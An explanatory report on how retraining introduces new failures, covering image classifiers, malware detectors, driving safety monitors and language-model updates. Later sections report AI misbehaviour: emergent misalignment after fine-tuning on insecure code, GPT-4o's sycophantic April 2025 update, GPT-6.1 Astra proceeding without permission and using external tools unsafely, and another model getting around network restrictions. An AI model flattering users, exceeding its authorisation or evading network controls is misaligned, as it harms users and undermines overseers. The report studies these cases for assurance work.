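| Larger network of a different design | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% | 2.8 |
| Twice the images per class, trained from scratch | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% | 2.2 |
| Twice the images per class, fine-tuned from the old weights | 28.58% | 24.92% | 3.28% | 6.94% | 2.1 |
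| Twice as many classes, trained from scratch | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% | 3.70% | 0.5 |

Every update caused errors on some images that the old model had classified correctly. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced an NFR of 3%. The first row is a baseline in which only the randomness of training changed, and more than 6% of the images still went from right to wrong.

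Doubling the number of images is the closest of these updates to a safety repair. Fine-tuning introduced fewer new errors than training from scratch, but it also fixed fewer old ones, so the ratio of new errors to fixes hardly changed. Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pre-trained network twice on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Although both runs started from the same weights, 7.77% of the test images flipped from right to wrong between the two results. A repair for one kind of stop sign would add a much narrower set of images than these experiments did, so its flip rate could be higher or lower.

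Adding classes did the most damage. Yan and colleagues tested this update only on images from the original 500 classes, but the new network chose among 1,000 labels and so had more ways to be wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes negative flips in such updates to smaller margins, which let a slight shift in the decision boundary overturn even a confident, correct prediction. A carmaker that adds "electric scooter" to its detector's labels should therefore check whether the new network still recognises the cyclists and pedestrians that the old one did.

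Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many images that stayed correct, so engineers can't reliably pick out the flips by uncertainty alone. They also found negative flips among the training images, so keeping an old image in the training set does not guarantee that the new network will get it right.

These error rates of 20% to 30% are far higher than a carmaker would accept. A network with fewer errors has a lower ceiling on its NFR, which was about 0.46% for the attack detector. But the share of errors that are new does not necessarily fall with the error rate. It was 13% to 17% when the ImageNet classifiers were trained on more images, and roughly half for the attack detector.

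More data does not always make successive updates more stable either. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) studied active learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses images for people to label and developers retrain the network on the enlarged dataset. This is similar to a carmaker's cycle of collecting difficult images and retraining. Accuracy rose on both CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The NFR between rounds fell on CIFAR-10 but rose on CIFAR-100.

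To find out why, the researchers repeated the experiment with subsets of CIFAR-100. The NFR fell over time with 5 or 20 classes and rose with 50 or 100. The researchers suggest that with many classes each one has few examples, so new images can move the decision boundary further. The NFR also rose when the classes were imbalanced. It fell with 15 equally common classes, but rose when the researchers cut the training images of seven classes to a fifth and the test images of the other eight to a tenth. Driving data are also imbalanced, with many ordinary cars and few people in wheelchairs, so a carmaker cannot assume that its updates will become less disruptive as its dataset grows.

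### Lost robustness and forgotten malware

After an update, a network can still classify an image correctly but be easier to fool. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) call an image a robustness negative flip if an attack algorithm cannot find a small change that misleads the old model but can find one that misleads the new model. They compared seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all designed to resist such attacks, on 2,000 test images. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range.

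When a more robust classifier replaced a less robust one, between about 2% and 6% of the images lost their protection. In one replacement, the share of images that the attacks could exploit fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. In that case, 144 images gained protection and 126 lost it, a net gain of 18. That gain is small enough that the choice of test images could account for all of it. These classifiers came from different research teams, so the figures describe replacing one model with another rather than retraining the same one. They still show why engineers cannot assume that a particular image will stay protected, even when the new model is more robust on average.

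Malware detectors are a better example of regular retraining, since their developers must keep up with new threats. Ghiani and colleagues studied Android detectors that used continual learning, meaning methods that update a model on new data while trying to preserve what it already learned. They found that as much as 3% to 6% of malware escaped detection after an update even though the previous version had caught it. This could happen even when the methods kept average performance on old data from falling.

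These flips matter more for a security product than their number suggests, because an attacker can keep old malware, or alter it slightly, and try it again after each update. The attacker can then choose the inputs on which the detector has become worse, so the average over a test set is a poor guide to the risk. Language models have negative flips too, and Sheng and Lu point out that they occur even when an update clearly improves the model overall.

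### When a new failure does more harm than an old one

Flip rates count every image equally, but failures differ in their consequences. Let H_fixed be the average harm from a failure that retraining removes, and H_broken the average harm from one that it introduces. If the test set reflects how often each case occurs in use, retraining lowers the expected harm only when

PFR × H_fixed > NFR × H_broken

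Retraining the attack detector fixed about 3.8 sessions for each one it broke, so it was beneficial unless the new failures were on average more than about 3.8 times as harmful as the ones it fixed. They could be if most of the fixed failures were false alarms and most of the new ones were missed attacks. Similarly, retraining a pedestrian detector could fix needless braking for shadows, which annoys passengers, but make the detector miss people in dark clothing.

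A test set may also contain too few of the cases in which the new failures occur, as with the gaze detector's extreme head angles. Engineers can correct for this if they have labelled the images by clothing and lighting. Otherwise they have to inspect the negative flips, which is often feasible because there are far fewer of them than test images.

Harm also depends on the people and machines around the network. They may have adapted to the old network's failures, and those adaptations may not work for the new ones.

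### Users who have learned when to trust the system

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses an invented case to explain why a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. A doctor works with a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year, she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

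They tested the idea with paid online workers in a game. In each round, a worker saw an object, such as a blue square, and had to decide whether it was defective. An AI assistant recommended an answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The worker could instead have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects the assistant got wrong.

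Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers updated the assistant to 85% accuracy. For one group of workers, the new assistant made errors only on objects the old one had also got wrong, and these workers did better after the update. For another group, the new assistant misclassified some objects the old one had classified correctly. Their performance dropped below that of workers who kept the less accurate assistant, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors.

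With these payoffs, an update that makes the assistant more accurate can still remove almost all the income a worker earns from using it. Suppose a worker has learned the old pattern perfectly and accepts the assistant's answer on the 80% of objects where it was always right before the update. This earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. The updated assistant is wrong on 15% of objects. If all of these are among the objects where the worker trusts it, the same behaviour earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object.

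Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining preserves correct answers in three high-stakes tasks: predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. They trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and measured the share of the first model's correct answers that the second also got right. The remaining share, which the second model got wrong, is the conditional negative flip rate. It ranged from 24% to 60% depending on the task and the type of model, even though the second model always scored better overall. The rates are this high partly because a model trained on 200 examples gets many answers right by luck.

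Workers in the game recovered as they learned the new errors, so some of the harm was temporary. They also saw the result of each decision immediately and risked only 16 cents. Drivers who supervise a partly automated car have a harder task. They may have learned over months that the car always stops at a particular junction, and they might not find out that an update has changed this until the car drives into the junction. Bansal and colleagues mention over-the-air updates to Tesla's Autopilot as a setting with similar problems.

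Bansal and colleagues define an update as compatible with a user if it preserves the correct answers on the inputs where that user trusts the system. This suggests a more modest goal than eliminating negative flips, since the doctor could tolerate new errors on patients whose predictions she always double-checks. But a developer with thousands of users cannot know what each of them trusts, so Bansal and colleagues instead try to reduce all new errors.

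### Monitors that catch the old failures

Engineers often pair a network with a safety monitor, a simpler system that watches for danger and can apply the brakes. The monitor's coverage is the probability that it prevents harm when the network fails. The failures that get past both are

remaining failure rate = network failure rate × (1 − coverage)

The monitor's coverage in this formula can change with each retraining because it depends on which failures the network leaves for the monitor to catch, so an earlier measurement may no longer apply. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians and the monitor catches 95% of those misses, leaving 0.10% of pedestrians undetected. If retraining halves the misses to 1% but the monitor catches only 80% of them, 0.20% of pedestrians go undetected. An engineer who assumed coverage was still 95% would have predicted 0.05%.

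Out of 10,000 pedestrians, the old detector missed 200, and the monitor caught 190 of those. Retraining fixed 120 of these 190 cases, which did not make the car safer because the monitor was already catching them. It also introduced 20 new misses, and the monitor caught only 10 of those. The retrained detector therefore misses 100 pedestrians, of whom the monitor catches 80, so the number missed by both rises from 10 to 20.

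The extra ten undetected pedestrians all come from negative flips. If retraining had fixed 100 of the failures the monitor caught and introduced no new ones, coverage would still have fallen from 95% to 90%, but the same ten pedestrians would have gone undetected. On a fixed set of images with an unchanged monitor, lower coverage is harmful only when the network has new failures that the monitor misses.

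*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network drove a car through a town, and a monitor used lidar and conventional software to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training, labelled C1 to C5, and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios combining 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds.

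The researchers first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same drive with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before the crash, to see whether the monitor could have prevented it. With this setup, the monitor could not cause a crash by braking unnecessarily, so the results leave out one way a real monitor can do harm.

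The table compares C2 with C5, the two versions that crashed least without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Monitor coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
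| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, further training made the car crash less often without the monitor but more often with it. With twice the vehicles, C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 when neither was monitored and 18% more when both were. Averaged over all traffic levels, the monitored car's crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who combined C5's unmonitored crash rate with the coverage measured for C2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

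Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur and do not claim that it is common. Their simulated car was immature, crashing about once every few kilometres, and they trained only one sequence of networks. A commercial system has far fewer crashes left to prevent, and this experiment can't show whether its remaining failures would be harder or easier for a monitor to detect. The monitor helped every version of the network, but the result rules out a safety argument that treats the monitor's coverage as constant.

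### Backup channels that share new failures

Retraining one of two sensors can make them fail together more often, as in the earlier example of a camera and a radar. Even without retraining, a second channel may help less than engineers expect. If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conventional software in which adding a second, differently designed program typically reduced failures by only a factor of 10 to 100. With these two channels, both would then fail together once in 100,000 to once in a million demands. Programmers working separately had made similar mistakes because some inputs were hard for everyone.

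Bloomfield and colleagues warn that retraining could reduce even this smaller benefit if a camera network starts to miss objects that the lidar detects poorly. TIGARS did not test whether this happens, and its engineers say only that nothing they observed rules it out.

The project also tried ensembles, which combine the outputs of several neural networks. Retraining improved the ensembles' average results, but they too had regression faults.

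### The case for retraining despite new failures

Rejecting the attack detector's update avoids 784 new errors but keeps about 3,000 old ones. Unless the new errors are much worse, rejecting the update does more harm than installing it. Doubling the training data for the ImageNet classifiers also corrected more than twice as many errors as it introduced. People notice failures an update causes more readily than failures it would have prevented, so a company worried about blame may retrain too slowly.

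Delaying retraining can also make the old network perform worse as the world changes. Ghiani and colleagues cite a testing institute that records about 450,000 new malware samples a day, and note that detectors deteriorate quickly without updates. Driving data also go out of date, as the electric scooter example showed, though more slowly.

Even the simulator experiment gives some support to further training. A carmaker that stopped at C1, the earliest version, for fear of what later training might do would have kept the most dangerous of the five versions. With the monitor in use, C5 had fewer crashes than C1 at all four levels of traffic. The reduction ranged from 16% in the heaviest traffic to 45% in the default traffic.

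However, this argument overlooks that engineers can work around a failure they know about. If they know that the car misses a certain stop sign, they can keep it away from roads that have that sign. The old failure then causes little harm, and fixing it mainly lets the car drive on those roads again. The new failures can occur anywhere, and the carmaker cannot plan routes around them until it knows what they are. Retraining may therefore raise the risk even if it fixes far more errors than it introduces.

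Restrictions are less useful when the failure is not tied to a place or a recognisable condition. If the detector sometimes misses pedestrians in dark clothing, the carmaker cannot avoid such pedestrians without taking its cars off the road at night. Bloomfield and colleagues note that no theory yet guarantees that the benefits of retraining outweigh its regression faults, or shows that such a guarantee is impossible. Engineers therefore have to compare the benefits with the regression faults for each update.

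A carmaker can keep the old version in service while it examines the new one, but the known failure will keep causing harm during that time. Suppose that failure causes one dangerous event per million kilometres and the fleet drives two million kilometres a week. Each extra week of testing then means two more dangerous events, unless the carmaker can restrict the cars in the meantime. The extra week is worthwhile only if it is likely to uncover new failures that would have done more harm than that.

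## Does the same happen when language models are fine-tuned or updated?

After an update, language models also get some questions wrong that they used to answer correctly. When a question has one correct answer, engineers can count these negative flips as they do for an image classifier. But people mostly use language models for open-ended requests, and an update can change a model's manner or judgement in ways that can't be checked against a list of correct answers.

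### Right answers lost between versions

Sheng and Lu compared successive releases from four families of openly available models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always chooses the most probable next piece of text. Each model then gives the same answer to a question every time, so the flips come from the update rather than chance. The table shows the conditional negative flip rate, which is the share of questions the old version answered correctly that the new version got wrong.

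| Test | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 29.3% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| GPQA (harder multiple choice) | 41.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | 2.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
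| MBPP (programming) | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 12.9% |

The new version was more accurate in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1, which lost 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro. Qwen 3 gained 2.1 points on the same 3,000 questions, a net gain of about 63 correct answers, but got 365 questions wrong that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly. It must therefore have correctly answered about 428 questions that Qwen 2.5 had got wrong.

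One of the broken answers concerns a teacher who gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen 2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. Qwen 3 answered $2,925, which is the income from 13 classes, so it seems to have counted the classes for only one weekday instead of five.

Lucky guesses explain part of the higher rates. On GPQA, guessing gives the right answer 25% of the time, and the old models got only about 28% to 33% right. A model that guesses again after an update will get three-quarters of its lucky answers wrong. The lowest rate in the table, 2.6%, comes from a test on which the old model solved more than 90% of the problems. At the other extreme, Mistral 0.2 solved only 449 of the MATH problems, and its successor failed on 248 of those.

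On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence helped identify the answers an update broke, but much less when the test wasn't limited to questions the old model got right. On those questions, confidence was lower for a randomly drawn broken answer than for a surviving one 82% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%. The lower figure is more relevant to a company running a chatbot, which usually doesn't know which of its past answers were right.

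Comparing the two versions' probabilities for each option has the same weakness. If engineers know that the old answer was right, the comparison finds the broken answers almost perfectly, since any changed answer must be wrong. Otherwise its success rate is 67% to 77%, because many changed answers are corrections. For programs and harder mathematics, the amount by which the update changed the probability of the generated text was often a better signal. Sheng and Lu suggest this is because a program can be fluent and generated with high confidence but still fail through an error in any line. They also tried sending the riskiest questions back to the old model, with mixed results.

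These percentages do not apply to the largest current models. Those models make fewer errors on such tests, which lowers the highest negative flip rate they can have, and many of them reason at length before they answer. Sheng and Lu switched off this reasoning in Qwen 3, the only model in their study that had it. Each pair also consists of two public releases, so the rates reflect everything the developers changed between them rather than the effect of fixing one failure.

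### Programs that stop running

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of update: fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models into one) and new releases. Its tool has two models write Python programs for the same tasks, ten times per task, and checks the programs with unit tests and code analysis. The tasks come from HumanEval+, which has 164 short algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that use software libraries.

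The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of programs with each fault. A positive number means the update made the fault more common. The first number in each cell is for HumanEval+ and the second is for BigCodeBench.

| Update | Incorrect programs | Syntax errors | Missing imports or declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, fine-tuned on Kotlin | −2.0 / −3.4 | +12.9 / +0.7 | +1.9 / −3.4 |
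| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, fine-tuned on Kotlin | −14.9 / −9.3 | +1.0 / +3.4 | −1.2 / −1.7 |
| CodeLlama merged with Llama 2 | +18.7 / −6.7 | +9.0 / +30.8 | −3.5 / −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder merged with other coding models | −26.0 / −2.0 | −1.2 / −0.3 | −0.8 / −1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | −4.2 / +12.2 | +0.1 / +2.6 | +10.7 / +51.6 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-4o mini | −3.5 / −11.4 | −0.6 / +0.3 | −10.6 / −28.3 |

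Abbassi and colleagues suspect that learning the syntax of Kotlin, another programming language, disturbed what the models knew about Python's. Their fine-tuned CodeLlama still produced slightly fewer incorrect programs on both sets of tasks. A program with a syntax error can't pass its tests, so other kinds of failure must have become about 15 points less common on HumanEval+.

The move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o is the closest of these to an update that ordinary users experienced. On the library tasks, GPT-4o left out a necessary import or declaration far more often. A programmer can add a missing import in seconds, but software that runs the generated code automatically will fail. GPT-4o mini reversed much of this increase and produced fewer incorrect programs. But its programs ran measurably slower than GPT-4o's on 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks, which a team that tested only for correctness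 would have missed.

These are all net changes, so, like changes in accuracy, they do not show how many tasks each update fixed and how many it broke.

### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds on subjects unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues described a case of this in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) explain in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that the requests were ordinary and that no comment in the answers acknowledged the flaw.

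The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to the publisher's summary on Nature Asia. The model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. The summary cites a reply to a philosophical question in which the model said that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in two controls, in which Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered too.

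The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model. Drake and Eberstadt report that the original study found rates of roughly 50% for GPT-4.1 but only 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The questions were chosen to bring out misaligned behaviour, so these figures don't show how often everyday answers would be misaligned.

Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have wide effects. This matters for re-testing because engineers who fine-tuned a model on code and then tested only its code would have missed the change in its other answers. The researchers deliberately trained the model on harmful examples, however, so this is not a case of a repair going wrong.

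### A feature behind the broad change

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They began by showing that the effect also occurs outside code, fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. Each set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

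They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a second network called a sparse autoencoder to break the activity into 2.1 million separate features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became misaligned.

The strongest feature normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers could also use its increase to distinguish every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

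Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice about cars more probable, which lowers the training loss, but the same character also gives bad advice about everything else. This is the interference through shared weights described earlier, but here the researchers could identify what the subjects shared. How the behaviour spreads is unclear, according to Nature Asia's summary of the original study.

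The toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning. In models trained on code, misaligned answers appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure, and in models trained on health advice, they appeared when 25% were wrong. The feature had already become more active when 5% of the examples were insecure or wrong, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Wang and colleagues caution that this was an easy case, because they already knew what behaviour to look for and compared the model before and after only a brief period of training.

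Further fine-tuning reversed most of the damage. Training the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar number of correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%, but left it more likely to write insecure code than the version retrained on secure code. An engineer who tested only for misaligned answers would have missed this remaining problem.

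Another remedy, pushing a model away from an internal direction during training, can make misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt studied a direction similar to the one above in Qwen2.5 models. When they trained a model on bad medical advice, about 24% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they repeated the training while pushing the model away from that direction, the rate rose to about 50%. It rose in all three training runs, and pushing in random directions did not have this effect.

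The training method also mattered. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and needs less computation. The model then gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on the same data. Training fewer weights therefore did not prevent misalignment. They tested only one model family and ran some experiments only once, so these results don't show which method is safer in general.

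Fine-tuning on harmless data may also cause milder changes. In preliminary work, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless text written by people. This training is closer to what a company might do when it adapts a model to its own documents, but the effect was much weaker than with harmful data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

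An update can make a deployed model worse than the month-old version it replaces, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

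The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

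An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If training uses only the main signal, it favours the candid answer. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and user feedback a weight of 0.4, the totals are:

candid: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

flattering: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

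Training now rewards flattery, although the main signal still scores responses as it did before. The new behaviour follows from the new objective, as it did with the extra weight on pedestrian images.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before deployment measured sycophancy. The company decided to release the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

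The trial with users could not provide an independent check, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings that training had used as a reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, they will approve of it in the trial too. The expert testers' impressions did not share this weakness, but the company had no agreed way of weighing them against the numbers.

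By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update reached many people even in four days.

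This update is direct evidence that retraining a large deployed model for one improvement can damage other behaviour without the tests catching it, although the update was not made to fix one particular failure and OpenAI published no flip rates for it. OpenAI's explanation is only an early assessment, and the company did not report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery disappeared.

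### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

In September 2026 OpenAI found a different kind of problem before release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it said it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within scope and authorisation and in how it told users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

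But Jain said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up on a task when it becomes difficult. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Jain describing a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding laziness "even when it hits friction".

The two could conflict when, for example, an agent needs a file from a folder it cannot open. It can stop and ask the user, or it can look for another way in. Users who have let it act freely may find the question lazy, while others will be alarmed if it does not ask. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, testers saw the model continue without asking for permission and use external tools when this was unsafe.

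However, nobody has shown that training against laziness caused the other problem. Jain described it as a trade-off, but OpenAI has not published the changes it made or the rates it measured. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company still planned to investigate what caused the regression. The case is separate from OpenAI's pause of training that month, which concerned a different model. Mint reports that this other model had got around the company's network restrictions on 20 September.

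The most useful difference from April 2025, for assurance, is that OpenAI tested whether the new Astra stayed within its authorisation. It did worse, so OpenAI held it back even though it performed better on difficult tasks. In April 2025, OpenAI had not required a test of GPT-4o for the behaviour that went wrong.

### Why regressions are harder to count than in a classifier

Updating a language model can also introduce failures, including kinds that did not occur in the old version and that the test set did not cover. This is because a language model can produce any text, whereas a retrained stop-sign detector can only give a wrong label from a fixed list.

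Many requests also have no single right answer. Two replies to someone who wants to leave their job may differ in every word and both be reasonable, so a change of wording is not a flip. Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge the replies. Drake and Eberstadt found that their judge's verdicts on misalignment matched GPT-4o's for 97.8% of 678 answers. They also scored 100 answers themselves and agreed with the judge on all of them.

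Judges can do much worse on other tasks. Abbassi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge whether programs were correct and compared its verdicts with unit tests. It was right 80% of the time but found only 40% of the incorrect programs. It rejected one correct program on the false grounds that neither "grunt" nor "prune" contains the letters "run". According to its verdicts, fine-tuning CodeLlama had made its programs worse by 3 percentage points, but the unit tests showed an improvement of 2. An engineer who relied on the judge would have rejected the update because of a decline that the unit tests did not show.

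The measured rate of misalignment also depends on which answers are counted. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original insecure-code experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.8% of all answers. If an update makes a model less coherent, the first rate can rise while the second falls.

Chance adds a further difficulty. Chatbots usually choose each piece of text at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. If the probability of a right answer is p, then among questions answered correctly the first time, the share answered wrongly the second time is

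1 − p

If a model answers each question correctly with probability p = 0.9, comparing single answers from two runs would give a conditional negative flip rate (the share of initially correct answers that become wrong) of 10%, even though the model had not changed.

Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but it exaggerates small changes when the top answers are almost equally likely. If there are only two options and an update lowers the probability of the right one from 51% to 49%, the model's answer flips, although users who receive random samples would hardly notice. Repeating each question gives a fairer comparison but needs many repetitions. If the chance of a right answer falls from 90% to 80%, ten attempts with each version will average nine right answers before the update and eight after, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

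Rare behaviour is the hardest to detect. Suppose an update makes a model give a dangerous reply once in every 1,000 answers. Testers who sample 800 answers, as Drake and Eberstadt did for most of their models, have a 45% chance of seeing no dangerous replies. A service that gives a million such answers a day would give about 1,000 dangerous ones.

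## Can a repair be confined to the failure it is meant to fix?

Because retraining can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change, researchers have looked for more selective ways to repair a network. Tanno and colleagues compare a good repair to medical treatment, in that it should correct the known failures and similar future ones while leaving the healthy part of the model as intact as possible.

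A repair should correct similar failures and leave the network's other behaviour unchanged, but these aims conflict. The repair must change the network's answers for some images that the engineers have never seen, while preserving most of its answers for such images. If the network missed a stop sign in one photograph, a repair that works only for that photograph is useless, because the next video frame differs in thousands of pixels. But if the repair makes the network report a stop sign for everything red and octagonal, the car will also stop for some advertisements. The engineers would have to know which images count as similar, and they cannot work this out because they have no definition of a stop sign in pixels.

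Finding a small repair is hard even when engineers can define the correct outputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) asks whether changing at most k weights can make a network's output correct for every input in a given region. A solver must find one set of weights and show that it works for all of those inputs. If the weights can take only finitely many values, this puts the problem in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe contains harder problems than ordinary verification. The paper conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in that class.

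### Retraining with a penalty for change

Besides keeping the old training data in the retraining run, engineers can add a penalty to the loss for departing from the old model. Elastic weight consolidation, which Tanno and colleagues build on, penalises changes to the weights:

penalty = (μ/2) Σ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

Here θⱼ⁰ is the old value of weight j, Fⱼ estimates how sensitive the old model's predictions are to that weight, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Tanno and colleagues first find the training examples that conflict with the repair. They then train the model to predict those examples less well, using a penalty of this kind to protect what it learned from the others.

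Yan and colleagues penalise changes to the outputs instead. Their method, focal distillation, adds this term to the ordinary loss:

penalty = Σ [α + β · cᵢ] · ½ ‖s_new(xᵢ) − s_old(xᵢ)‖²

The sum runs over the training images. The scores s are the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model classified image i correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two models' scores for an image differ by 1 for one label and agree on the rest. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty is 0.5 if the old model was wrong and 3 if it was right. The penalty therefore restricts changes to the scores less on images the old model got wrong.

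Yan and colleagues tested several settings by training the same small ImageNet classifier twice. The first network had an error rate of 30.24%.

| Training of the second network | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Equal penalty on all images (α = 1, β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Penalty only where the old model was right (α = 0, β = 1) | 31.52% | 5.25% |
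| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Stronger focus (α = 1, β = 20) | 33.55% | 6.94% |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips (new errors on images the first network classified correctly) for a small rise in the error rate. But the rates imply that positive flips, where the second network corrects the first one's errors, also fell, from 6.39% to 2.12%. The method mostly made the two networks agree, which is harmless when nothing needs fixing, but a repair is supposed to produce positive flips. When the second network had twice as many images per class to learn from, focal distillation lowered negative flips from 3.98% to 2.85% and positive flips from about 8.9% to 6.5%, losing roughly two corrections for each new error it avoided. When the update added new classes, the method lowered negative flips only from 8.05% to 7.37%.

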